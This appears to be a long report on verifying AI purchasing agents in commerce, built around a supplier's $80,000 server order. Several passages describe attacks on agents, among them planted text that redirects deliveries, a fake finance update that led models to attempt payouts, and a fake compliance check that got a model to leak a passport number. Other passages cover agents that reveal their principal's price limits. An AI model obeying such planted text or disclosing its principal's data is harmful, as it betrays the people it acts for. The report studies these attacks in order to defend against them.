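| The firm can pay $80,000 in 30 days | A sentence in the agent's message | Unverified | |

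Ordinary code would then apply the supplier's rule. If the rule is to give credit only when all four claims are verified and in date, the code refuses credit here and offers other terms the supplier allows, such as payment in advance or a first order of $10,000. The supplier's agent can explain this to the purchasing agent and ask for a bank guarantee. If one arrives, a checking program verifies the bank's signature and updates the fourth row.

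This would work only if the checking program alone could write in the status column. A language model could read the column but not change it, however persuasive the stranger was. If a status was missing, the code would treat the claim as unverified. Agents that summarised the conversation would pass on the record's reference number so that the next program could look up the original. Each status would apply to one claim only, so a verified company name wouldn't raise the status of the approval.

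Some evidence suggests that rules enforced by code work more consistently than rules left to the model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tests software that checks negotiating agents' messages against a protocol and repairs the ones that break it. With both models tested, the checks made the results vary less, and structured protocols raised the share of successful negotiations to 100 percent. It also includes an auction in which bidders do best by bidding honestly. One model behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts, while the other hardly did at all. However, checking that a message has the right form is easier than checking that it's true.

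Hu hasn't built or tested a complete system. The code protects only the actions connected to it, so if the purchasing agent can get the delivery address changed through a different program after the order has passed, a thief can still redirect the servers. The code also turns away honest buyers who lack the right documents, which in the earlier figures could cost the supplier most of what the check was worth.

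Conversation is still useful because the model can ask an honest buyer without papers what other evidence it has and agree on terms that suit both sides. The code limits the supplier's loss if the model is wrong.

### A test that would settle more of it

None of the haggling or market experiments gave agents a choice between a claim and a proof. A better test would have a supplier's agent handle several hundred orders for servers. Some would come from honest firms with valid credentials, some from honest firms without them, and some from impostors who only claim to have approval and money. The test would compare three versions of the supplier's system:

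- The model reads the claims and any proofs as ordinary text and decides.
- The model also sees the status record but still decides.
- Code enforces the record, and the model negotiates within it.

If conversation is enough, the first version should do about as well as the third on *s* − *f*, and it might do better by accepting honest firms that lack papers. If impostors often get past the first version but rarely past the second, the models mainly needed clearer information. If they often get past the second as well, enforcement is what matters. Each order should go through a summarising agent before the decision. The researchers should also repeat the test with cheap goods, since a model may be less careful with a $3 bag of rice than with $80,000 of servers.

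The scoring could follow *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026). In this benchmark, the other side and the person the agent represents both follow fixed rules, and the tactics include deception. The researchers know whether each claim is true, so they can check what the agent did without asking another model to judge it. Scoring this way would avoid the disagreement among judges that made lies hard to count in the business-school exercises.

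The test would need many impostors. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the researchers can be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 1 percent. That still isn't very safe, because a thief who succeeds 1 percent of the time and tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting the servers. So the impostors should be able to start new conversations, and the researchers should count how many of them eventually succeed.

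## What a passed check still leaves unknown

Suppose the supplier's code enforces its rules, no impostor gets through, and everything it verified about the $80,000 order is true. The firm exists, the manager is authorized to order for it, the agent's limit is $90,000, and the bank confirms a balance of $100,000. The supplier can still lose its servers or end up in a dispute.

### Someone misleads an authorised agent

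While it looks for servers, the purchasing agent reads web pages, quotes and emails written by strangers. In one of them, a thief might tell purchasing agents that the firm's equipment now goes to a warehouse in another town. If the agent acts on this, it places an order within its limit and signs with its own key, but gives the wrong address. The supplier then ships $80,000 of servers to the thief, who did not need to steal a key or forge a document.

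Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with real authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), a June audit of three common toolkits for building agents, found that none of them guards against this by default. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit all let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but no fixed check decides whether the details of a request to use a tool are acceptable. An agent that may issue refunds could send any amount to any account, as long as the request has the right format. Developers can add a check, and Stripe's servers may do more, since the audit covered only public code.

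The remedy is to authorise each call with a separate program that compares the request with the firm's rules, such as a list of delivery addresses and a maximum amount, and refuses anything they don't allow. The model must have no way to change the rules, because an attacker who can get it to use a false address could also get it to add that address to the list.

Mellafe Zuvic built such a program and tested it. LangChain's default setup carried out a request to send a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the program blocked the same request. It also stopped 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and 29 by a model that was told why each earlier attempt had failed. It allowed all ten legitimate requests in a control test. These tests were small and were run by the program's author. Even if the 29 attempts had been independent, the result would be consistent with such attempts succeeding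 up to about 10 percent of the time.

In a related test of 27 models, cheap ones attempted the forbidden action in 60 percent of trials on average, and leading ones in 19 percent. When the attacker disguised the request as a routine update from the finance department, two cheap models attempted the payout in all ten of their trials. A firm that uses a cheap model for routine purchasing therefore needs the check more than one that uses a leading model.

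A list of approved suppliers is little use when a firm first deals with a new supplier, since that supplier isn't on it, but a list of delivery addresses still works because the firm's own premises haven't changed.

No such list can show whether the firm needs the servers, and an attacker can exploit that without giving the agent any instruction. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested an agent on 72 pairs of competing software packages. In each pair, one package's description made a false claim about the other, such as that its maintainers had stopped developing it. The agent chose the package whose description made the false claim all 72 times. It still did so 69 times when a valid digital signature was attached, and half of its replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature showed who had published the package, which is no evidence about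 a competitor's product. The claims misled thirteen other agents in 51 percent of decisions, though some models were almost never misled and others almost always were. Similarly, a manufacturer's website could falsely state that a rival has discontinued the servers the firm normally buys, leading the agent to place a valid order for the wrong ones.

Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher is entitled to make a claim. A seller may describe its own goods but may not announce that a competitor's are discontinued. Software can apply this rule by looking up who owns which product, without checking whether the claim is true. Removing the sentences that broke the rule cut the attack's success among the thirteen agents to 10 percent. The rule doesn't catch a seller that lies about its own goods.

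If courts apply the ordinary rules of agency, the firm generally owes the price of an order that was within its agent's actual authority, even if someone misled the agent. That changes if the supplier wrote the misleading text or had reason to suspect that the agent had been misled. Even when the firm owes the price, the supplier may have to sue for it, and a firm that regrets an order for some other reason can claim that somebody misled its agent.

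For an $80,000 order, the supplier can send the details, including the address, to a contact it found without the agent's help and wait for confirmation. For thousands of small orders, it would need a signed approval from the firm's own system that covers the goods and the address as well as the amount. Signed mandates therefore come closest to solving this, but a mandate that contains only a spending limit would let all of these orders through.

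### The firm withdraws the agent's authority

A mandate the manager signed for the whole month still verifies after the firm replaces the agent, so a copy of the old agent left running can order the servers.

The firm can limit this risk by issuing mandates that last only ten minutes and renewing them while the agent is authorized. If the firm stops renewing, the agent can order for at most ten more minutes, and for five on average. But 200 agents working around the clock would need 28,800 renewals a day, compared with 200 if each mandate lasted a day. If the renewal service went down for an hour, all 200 agents would have to stop buying.

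If a mandate lasts a month, the firm rarely has to renew it, but the supplier has to check at every order whether it is still valid. At a thousand orders a day, the supplier makes a thousand checks for each link in the delegation chain, and each link adds a chance of an outage.

The better choice depends mainly on how often the agent buys. An agent that orders servers twice a year doesn't need constant renewal, because it can request a ten-minute mandate when it is ready to order. The firm's system must still be online at that moment, but the supplier doesn't have to contact it.

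Neither method helps until the firm notices that something is wrong. If a thief has copied the agent's key, the renewal service will keep renewing the mandate for the thief. Word of a revocation also takes time to spread. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* reports that its systems for revoking website certificates protected Firefox users within three hours of the disclosure of an incident involving the certificate company eMudhra in November 2026. Three hours is fast for a browser, but an agent that places an order every minute could place 180 in that time.

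Some designs for agents don't include a check for revoked credentials. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for two agents to check each other without a central login service. The supplier's agent sends a random number, and the purchasing agent signs it together with its credentials, so a thief can't reuse a recorded answer. The supplier's agent then checks that it trusts the issuers, that the credentials belong to this agent and that none has expired. The paper doesn't describe a check for credentials that an issuer has cancelled early. The purchasing agent's controller can cut it off completely by removing its key from the public record, but the prototype keeps copies of these records to save time, so a supplier might not see the change at once.

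A supplier should check the mandate when it accepts the order and again just before the servers leave the warehouse. If the firm withdraws the agent's authority after that, it still owes the money. The rule on lingering authority may also protect the supplier. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director couldn't approve an agent whose authority can't be revoked, so a firm with such an agent may find it hard to blame the supplier.

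### The host alters the agent

Most users run their agents on computers operated by another company, the host, which can switch the agent to a cheaper model or edit its instructions. If the agent's key is stored there, the host or an intruder in its systems can also write and sign an order for $80,000 of servers. The supplier would still see the right key and a valid mandate.

One defence is attestation. Some processors have a sealed area that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change, and can sign a statement of which program is running inside it. This shows that a particular program is running on genuine hardware, provided that the chip maker is honest and nobody has extracted the hardware's keys, which attackers have done before. It doesn't cover a model the agent calls over the internet, unless the company running the model offers attestation too.

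*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes verifiable execution traces (VET), which extend the evidence to such agents. Each agent gets an identity document that lists its model, its tools and how to verify each. With every decision, the host must supply evidence of what the agent sent to the model and tools and what they returned. The supplier's software checks this trace against the document.

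One way to get the evidence is to pass the messages through a proxy, a relay program that runs in a sealed area and signs a record of them. Another is to have a notary, an independent service that helps set up the encrypted connection and signs a record without being able to read it. This resembles the method for proving a bank balance. Grigor and colleagues measured the delay for several models, including Claude Haiku 4.5:

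| Evidence | Time for one reply | What the supplier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 seconds | The host and the model provider |
| Proxy on secure hardware | 2.0 seconds | The hardware and the model provider |
| Notary, first message | 2.5 seconds | The notary and the model provider |
| Notary, 32nd message | 6.6 seconds | The notary and the model provider |

Across all the models, the proxy increased response time by at most about 20 percent. The notary increased it by 15 to 80 percent for the first message. By the 32nd message, replies took about two to seven times as long as without evidence, because the notary reprocesses the whole conversation each time. These delays hardly matter for an $80,000 order. Proving the model's calculations would be far slower. In a test the paper cites, it took about 15 seconds per token for a network of 61,000 parameters, which is tiny by modern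 standards.

A valid trace shows that the declared model, using the declared tools, produced the order. But the host can still delay the agent's messages or withhold some of them. If the agent chooses the most expensive servers in 5 percent of runs, a host paid by their manufacturer could run it 60 times, with a 95 percent chance of getting that order at least once, and forward only that trace. The host could also replay an old trace, although the supplier could detect this by sending a one-time number that the agent's input must include. And an agent that believed a false delivery address would still produce a valid trace.

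The firm can further protect itself by keeping the key that approves orders off the host's computers. The host could then propose a bad order but not approve it.

Xu and colleagues add two live checks of the agent's condition. In the first, the supplier's agent sets a small task, such as summarising a text, looking up the date and computing a hash, to see whether the other agent is online and its tools work. In the second, both agents compute a hash of their conversation so far. If the purchasing agent has restarted and forgotten that the price was $80,000, the hashes won't match. These two checks and the identity check together took about 13.5 seconds, even when 50 pairs of agents ran them at once.

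These checks are good at finding crashes and lost memory. A dishonest host could pass both by keeping a copy of the conversation and running a competent substitute model. The issuer tests which model the agent uses by looking for a hidden watermark in its text, but only before issuing the credential.

### The buyer is a front or decides not to pay

A front is a company that someone else secretly controls. *Global Shell Games* showed that it can be easy to set one up without proper identification. Suppose a man on a sanctions list pays a woman to act as director of a company with $100,000 in its account. She is the director and she approved the order, so every signature is genuine. The supplier has still sold to a buyer it must not deal with, and it may also find on day 30 that the account is empty.

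The supplier can ask who controls the company and compare the answer with the delivery address and the source of the money. A false answer may help the supplier in court later, but if everyone involved keeps to the story, checking credentials won't expose the lie. Payment in advance protects the supplier against nonpayment, but it doesn't make a forbidden sale legal.

Other firms have no hidden owner but still don't pay. No credential can rule this out, because the firm may not decide whether to pay until day 30.

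The supplier can change how much the firm loses by not paying. Suppose the supplier has a 60 percent chance of finding the firm and winning in court, in which case the firm must pay the $80,000 it owes plus $10,000 in costs. Not paying then costs the firm $54,000 on average, $26,000 less than paying. Forfeiting a $10,000 deposit as a penalty raises that to $64,000. If the firm would also need to spend $20,000 to replace the supplier, the total is $84,000, and paying is cheaper. An owner who plans to abandon the company anyway loses only the deposit.

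Small orders limit what a dishonest buyer can take. Suppose the supplier ships the servers in four equal batches and sends each only after the firm has paid for the last. Each non-payer can then take at most $18,000 of the $72,000 that the servers cost the supplier. With the earlier figures, the ten non-payers in a hundred would cost the supplier $180,000 instead of $720,000, and it would make $540,000 overall. But honest buyers would wait three months for their last batch, and some would go elsewhere.

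The batches should be the same size. If the supplier sends $10,000 of servers first and another $70,000 once the first bill is paid, a thief can pay that bill, resell the first servers for $8,750, and then take the second batch without paying.

Registries, mandates and execution traces can help show what was agreed, but they don't make anyone pay. The threat of a lawsuit may be enough for an established firm with assets and a reputation to protect. If the buyer is a front, the supplier needs a hold on funds, a letter of credit or payment in advance, because these leave the buyer little or no choice about paying.

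### The signature scheme fails

Nearly all of these checks depend on digital signatures. The company register signs its entry, the manager signs the mandate, the bank signs its guarantee, and the list of cancelled credentials is signed too. Someone who could forge the register's signature could invent a company and every approval that followed from it.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described weaknesses in the underlying mathematics that have always existed, so other researchers could find them too. The companies did not name an algorithm and are withholding their methods. They now plan to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

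Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from the US National Security Agency's advisory of 2 December. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many signature schemes use, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already called for larger curves or long RSA keys, so it would have given the same advice without a new attack. Xataka, in *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica*, points out that the earlier guidance doesn't explain why the agency now lists EdDSA, a signature scheme that mostly uses a 256-bit curve, among the algorithms to replace.

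If Valsorda is right, designs for agents are vulnerable to quantum attack. The AgentDID prototype signs with keys on secp256k1, a 256-bit curve that he doesn't name. The sample identity document in the VET paper lists a notary key on P-256, one of the curves he names. Ordinary websites are no further ahead on signatures. Xataka reports that in a test of 40 well-known sites, 37 used post-quantum encryption but none used post-quantum signatures, and 16 signed with P-256.

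Signatures have lagged behind encryption because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, while a forged signature is useful only if it is made while people still trust the scheme. Waiting made sense while the only known threat was a future quantum computer, but it doesn't if an ordinary computer can forge signatures. Mozilla's engineers assume that well-funded states may now be able to break at least one widely used system. They see an immediate threat only to high-value targets, which probably don't include a supplier of servers.

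Replacing signatures is slow because they depend on one another. According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, organisations must set up new root keys before they can reissue the certificates that rely on them. Mozilla notes that no publicly trusted authority on the web issues post-quantum certificates yet. That same week, Anthropic disclosed mathematical results about the type of problem behind the new post-quantum standards, and iTnews reports that an independent panel found the attack fell far short of breaking the standards.

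Until then, the firm could sign each order twice, once with the old scheme and once with a post-quantum one, so a forger would have to break both. The second signature helps only if the supplier can trust the key behind it, so the register or bank has to vouch for that key with a post-quantum signature too. For a large order, the supplier can also call the firm on a number it already trusts. A weak scheme also makes signatures less useful as evidence, because a firm that doesn't want to pay could claim somebody forged its order.

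### Which checks catch which failures

| What goes wrong | What catches it or limits the loss | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text changes the agent's order | The firm's own check of each order's details; confirmation through a separate contact | A bad order that fits the firm's rules |
| A false claim steers the agent's choice | A rule against claims about competitors' goods | A seller's lies about its own goods |
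| The firm has withdrawn the agent's authority | Short-lived mandates, or a live check repeated before shipping | Orders placed before the firm notices a theft |
| The host changes the model or instructions | Attestation, execution traces, and an approval key kept off the host | Outputs that the host delays or selects |
| The host replays an old trace | A one-time number from the supplier | Repeated runs until one gives the order the host wants |
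| The agent has crashed or lost the conversation | A test task and a comparison of conversation hashes | A dishonest host with a good substitute |
| The company is a front | Questions about control; payment in advance or a bank's promise | A consistent false story, and so a forbidden sale |
| The firm decides not to pay | Lawsuits, deposits, equal batches, or a bank's promise | The first batch, and any loss above the deposit |
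| Someone forges a signature | A second, post-quantum signature; a call to a known number | Forgeries wherever the old scheme is enough |

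## What checking costs in privacy and access

Honest buyers bear much of the burden of these checks. To get its servers on credit, the firm may have to disclose its purchasing manager's identity, her approval limit and its bank balance to a supplier it has never met. If its agent asks five suppliers for a quote, all five may see this information, although only one gets the order. A firm without the right documents may get no answer.

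Critics say routine checks expose principals' private information and shut out newcomers, and they fear that a handful of companies will end up deciding whose agent may trade. Meta, whose assistant Muse shops for its users, argues that a business that refuses a personal agent refuses the customer behind it, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* (2026). Perplexity, which Amazon is suing over its shopping agent, accuses Amazon of denying people the right to have an agent, which it compares to an employee. Shops don't normally ask a customer's assistant for proof of employment before a sale.

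Both companies sell agents, but people with less to gain make related points. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, hopes that independent agents will help people find the best deals and get round manipulative web design, as a counterweight to the large platforms. If those platforms choose which agents count as trustworthy, they can keep out the ones that cost them money. The Journal's opinion piece *Could an AI agent work for you* warns that agents may end up working only inside networks of corporate partners, much as films are now scattered across rival streaming services. Meta already has deals with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. A start-up with three employees would struggle to get the same deals, even if its agent were honest.

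Companies that build the checks reply that the alternative is often a ban. At a November webinar reported by Biometric Update, Indicio's speakers argued that blocking every agent stops a thief who has hijacked a customer's account but also shuts out the customer. In their design, a government, bank or airline issues the customer a credential, which she uses to authorise her agent. The agent shows each business only the information required for the task, and can check the business in return. Businesses would rely on shared lists of approved issuers, so no single company would have to approve every agent.

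Which side is right depends on what a business would do without the check. The supplier that lost $2,600 on the average stranger would refuse all strangers, so a check lets it accept some good customers. A shop that takes cash would serve everyone, so a check can only turn people away.

### Why an optional check becomes compulsory

Making a check optional may not protect the privacy of a firm that declines it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if a firm could easily prove something good about itself, and everyone knows this, others will take its silence as a bad sign. Economists call this result unravelling.

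Suppose buyers' funds are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and suppliers give better terms to buyers they think have more. Suppliers assume that a buyer who proves nothing has the average, $50,000, so every buyer with more than that gains by proving it. The remaining buyers have between $0 and $50,000, so suppliers now assume $25,000, and every buyer with more than that gains by proving it. This continues until every buyer with any money has a reason to prove its balance.

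Now suppose a proof costs the buyer the equivalent of $10,000, counting both the fee and the harm from letting strangers see its finances. A buyer proves its balance only if that beats silence by more than $10,000, so the process stops early:

| Round | Free proof: silence suggests | Who then proves | $10,000 proof: silence suggests | Who then proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | Above $50,000 | $50,000 | Above $60,000 |
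| 2 | $25,000 | Above $25,000 | $30,000 | Above $40,000 |
| 3 | $12,500 | Above $12,500 | $20,000 | Above $30,000 |
| End | $0 | Everyone | $10,000 | Above $20,000 |

The last row is calculated from the buyer who is indifferent between proving and staying silent. If that buyer has *t* dollars, it keeps *t* − 10,000 by proving and *t*/2 by staying silent. These are equal when *t* is $20,000. Four in five buyers have more than that, so they pay for the check even though nobody requires it.

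Many buyers would prefer a world without the check. If no buyer could prove how much money it had, suppliers would treat every buyer as having $50,000. Once the check exists, a buyer with $30,000 pays for it and ends up as if it had $20,000. Among buyers, only those with more than $60,000 come out ahead. Suppliers also gain, because they stop giving credit to buyers who can't pay.

A check that reveals only a yes or no can still expose buyers who refuse it. Suppose a fifth of buyers have more than $80,000, the rest are spread evenly below that, and the only available check is a threshold proof that a balance exceeds $80,000. Buyers who can pass have a reason to offer the proof, so suppliers conclude that the others have $40,000 on average. A buyer with $70,000 that has never agreed to a check then gets worse terms than it did before the proof was available. If proofs are also available at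 $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000, suppliers can infer which of five bands each buyer is in from the proofs it doesn't offer.

Not showing proof of funds hurts a buyer less when some buyers have no way to get it, because suppliers can't tell whether a buyer without proof is poor or just lacks the paperwork. If half of all buyers can't get proof and it is free for the rest, suppliers would estimate the funds of a buyer who shows none at about $41,000. If only one buyer in ten can't get it, the estimate falls to about $24,000. So a new firm whose bank doesn't issue credentials gets worse terms as other firms obtain them, even though the firm itself hasn't changed. This adds to the disadvantages newcomers already face while building a record.

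The argument depends on suppliers drawing the right conclusion from silence. The GPT-5.1 buyers in the repair market ignored the sellers' incentives, so a supplier's agent might make a similar mistake. But a supplier whose code refuses credit to anyone with an unverified claim doesn't need to infer anything, because the code treats silence the same as a failed check.

### What selective disclosure hides

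Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential show some of its contents and hide the rest. A driver could prove that she is over 18 without giving her name or address. Similarly, the firm's agent could prove that the manager may approve an $80,000 order without showing her date of birth or approval limit.

This protects the contents of the credential, but the supplier may learn as much from how the agent presents it. According to Indicio's speakers, an agent that shows the same key everywhere lets sites track where its owners travel. Suppose the firm's agent asks one company about servers, another about cooling equipment and a third about floor space. If the three compare records and find the same key, they can work out that the firm is planning a data centre. The issuer's signature can also link the enquiries if the agent shows the same signed credential each time.

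Indicio's remedy is to give the agent an unlinkable connection with each business. This removes some of the supplier's protection, because the agent can't build a reputation from 200 invoices paid under 200 different keys. It also rules out shared tags, which would let suppliers notice when several balance proofs come from the same account.

Selective disclosure also protects the firm less as a deal progresses. An agent can ask for a quote anonymously, but an order for servers needs a delivery address, and an invoice needs a name. Small answers also add up, so a supplier that may ask ten yes-or-no questions about a balance between $0 and $100,000 can narrow it to about $100 by halving the range each time. The firm's software should limit the number of questions as well as how much each answer reveals.

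If suppliers check every agent against one company's central list, that company learns of every purchase. Indicio's speakers add that the company can charge for each check, and that agents stop working if its system fails. Indicio sells a rival design, but the privacy problem follows from how a central list works. Seeing every enquiry would also let the company spot a firm seeking credit from five suppliers at once. Suppliers could instead check a signed copy of the list in private, as they can with lists of cancelled credentials, but the copy may be out of date.

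### What an agent loses by saying too much

An agent that reveals its limit also weakens its firm's bargaining position. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured this effect with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, where both the principal and the other side follow fixed rules. It pairs each of 252 situations, such as refunds, hospital bills and second-hand sales, with seven tactics, which makes 1,764 scenarios. The agent gets private facts, a limit it must never go past, a range in which it must ask its principal before agreeing, and at most ten turns.

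The other side concedes gradually until it reaches its own limit. If the agent reveals its limit, the other side offers exactly that and refuses to move. Liu scores a deal at the agent's limit as 0 and the best deal available to a faithful agent as 1. If the firm would pay up to $90,000 for the servers and could get them for $80,000 at best, a score of 0.7 means it pays $83,000.

A simple program that bargained carefully averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the program's limit, the average fell to 0.00, and the share of scenarios that ended in a deal fell from 82 to 60 percent. In the server example, that sentence costs the firm $7,000 if the deal goes through.

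Liu also tested 17 language models with freely available weights. They revealed the principal's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model, and all but one revealed it more often than they broke it. For two small models, Liu inserted the revealing sentence into the agent's first message and compared these runs with ordinary ones. Where both runs ended in a deal and the model hadn't revealed the limit on its own, the sentence lowered the score by 0.30 for one model and 0.32 for the other, or about $3,000 on the servers.

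These are worst-case figures, because the scripted opponent always exploits what it learns. Language models often fail to, as the haggling over rice and soap showed, but a firm can't count on that, since a supplier could easily write a program that behaves like Liu's. The 17 models didn't include the leading companies' best, which may leak less private information.

The benchmark also shows how a thief can exploit agents' willingness to take part in checks. Fake checks look less suspicious as real ones become routine. In one negotiation, the other side's message included a fake automated compliance check, with a request that AI agents confirm the customer's passport number and home address. Gemma-4-12B sent both. Across the 17 models, agents followed planted instructions like these in 5 to 57 percent of the cases where they received them.

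Liu tried a code guard that stops an agent from agreeing to anything without the required approval. On the one model tested, it prevented nearly all unauthorised deals but didn't reduce disclosures, because it doesn't read the messages. A firm would do better to keep its bank details and limits out of the model's reach, for example in a separate program that identifies whoever is asking and answers only questions the firm has approved.

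### How businesses treat unfamiliar agents

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines barred outside AI agents from booking its flights. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the airline warned that an AI assistant with a customer's password could leak private data, buy things by mistake, alter the account or spend the customer's frequent-flyer miles. It added that an agent checking in for a passenger could break federal rules, because passengers must confirm that their bags contain no banned items.

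United's terms go further than those reasons require. According to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*, an agent needs written permission to search, book or buy on United's site or app, even if a person supervises it and approves every step. Under the passenger contract, United may cancel a booking made by an AI agent without notice, and the ban covers travel agencies too. United says it doesn't yet work with any outside agent, so a valid credential, a signed mandate and proof of funds don't currently get an agent access.

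Better checks could address United's stated worries. An agent with its own limited credential wouldn't need the customer's password, and the customer could make the baggage declaration herself. Credentials wouldn't resolve the other objection that Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, raised at an event in Chicago: "I don't want to create another middleman." The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that United wants to keep control of the customer and avoid the cost of a surge in automated searches. JetBlue's president said airlines also worry that AI intermediaries could one day ask for payment, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents*.

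Delta is more open, though its position is not entirely clear. In October, VirasoroVirtual listed it among the companies that stop agents from booking. Delta had told TechCrunch that it had no integration for such bookings but had not confirmed that it blocked particular agents, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. After United's announcement, Delta said that properly authenticated AI tools may complete certain bookings and that customers are responsible for authorising them, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*.

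Shaikh reports in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents* that Bastian, Delta's chief executive, told Bloomberg of an imaginary customer, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is." Delta will answer an agent that asks about fares, and will let Lisa do things it knows she wants, such as checking in. Delta is relying on its existing relationship with her, which doesn't exist at first contact. If an intruder takes over her account, Delta may mistake the intruder for her.

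| Business | Policy on outside agents | What gets an agent in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | Bars them unless it has agreed | Written permission, so far given to none | Search Engine Journal |
| Delta | Allows certain bookings | Authentication, with the customer responsible | Travel Noire |
| Southwest | Shows its flights in ChatGPT | A customer who finishes the purchase on Southwest's site | Travel Noire |
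| eBay | Bars agents that buy for people | eBay's permission | Search Engine Journal |
| Yelp | Blocks agents that don't pay | A paid data licence | VirasoroVirtual |
| Walmart | Works with Meta's Muse | A partnership, though anti-bot checks still interrupt it | Engadget |

Delta is the only business in the table with a condition resembling the checks described so far. Most of the others ask for a commercial agreement, and none of these policies includes a general way for an unknown agent to gain access by proving whom it acts for.

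### Whether proof opens the gate

Verification may make it easier for websites to refuse agents. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, bases this argument on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 US Supreme Court ruling on computer fraud. On Srinivasan's reading, liability depends on whether somebody got past a technical barrier, not on whether they broke a written policy once inside. Websites have long asked automated visitors to stay away through a file called robots.txt, which visitors can ignore. Systems for verifying agents were built to make payments safe, but they also provide a technical barrier. A site that admits only agents with an accepted credential has a stronger case against any that get round the check.

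Amazon's dispute with Perplexity raises a similar issue. Amazon complains that Perplexity's browser, Comet, identifies itself as ordinary Chrome. Amazon wants companies that shop for customers to operate openly and to respect a site's decision not to deal with them. But an agent that identifies itself to a site that doesn't want agents is easy to block. Unravelling depends on proof earning better treatment, and here the agent does better by not identifying itself. A judge ordered Perplexity to stop its shopping agents, an appeals court overturned that order in August, and Amazon has filed an amended complaint.

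Companies that control access to other websites also have a lot of influence. Engadget reports that since 15 September, new sites on Cloudflare have by default allowed search crawlers but blocked agents on pages with advertisements. Owners can change the setting, but many people never change a default. The focus on pages with advertisements fits Perplexity's claim that Amazon fears fewer people will see its adverts, although it doesn't show Amazon's motives.

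Banks faced a similar choice over financial apps that relied on customers' passwords. Boris Kreiman, who runs a company that builds agents, told O'Connell in *United is the first airline to ban bookings from Meta's AI agent* that banks ended this reliance by introducing limited access tokens, spending limits and approval for each transaction. Kreiman would judge United by whether it builds an official route for verified agents, because without one a ban on "unauthorized" agents amounts to a ban on all of them.

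Congress could require such a route. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, released on 29 June, would make platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers maintain an interface for agents that users choose, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. Goodman notes that it would also need agents to owe legal duties to their users, and that these conditions don't exist yet. Airlines and shops below the threshold could still refuse agents, and so could a server supplier.

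An experiment could show whether verification helps agents gain access. Researchers would make the same purchase on several hundred sites as a person, as an unverified agent and as an agent with a credential, and count how often each succeeds. They would also vary whether the agent comes from a large company or an unknown one. They would need to repeat each attempt, since Engadget reports that Zillow's defences sometimes catch agents it means to allow. If verified agents got in far more often than unverified ones, and agents from unknown companies did about as well as those from large ones, verification would be opening access. If sites became stricter after adopting verification and still turned away agents that passed, they would mainly be using it to justify refusals. The researchers would need permission from sites like United's, whose terms forbid the test.

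Businesses could supply the other half of the evidence by publishing how many agents they refuse, why, and how often agents' orders go wrong compared with people's. So far there isn't much to count. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, but agents placed only 500 food orders and four rides, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. If one human order in a thousand goes wrong, Uber would need roughly 10,000 agent orders, or about 20 weeks at that rate, to tell whether agents are twice as risky.
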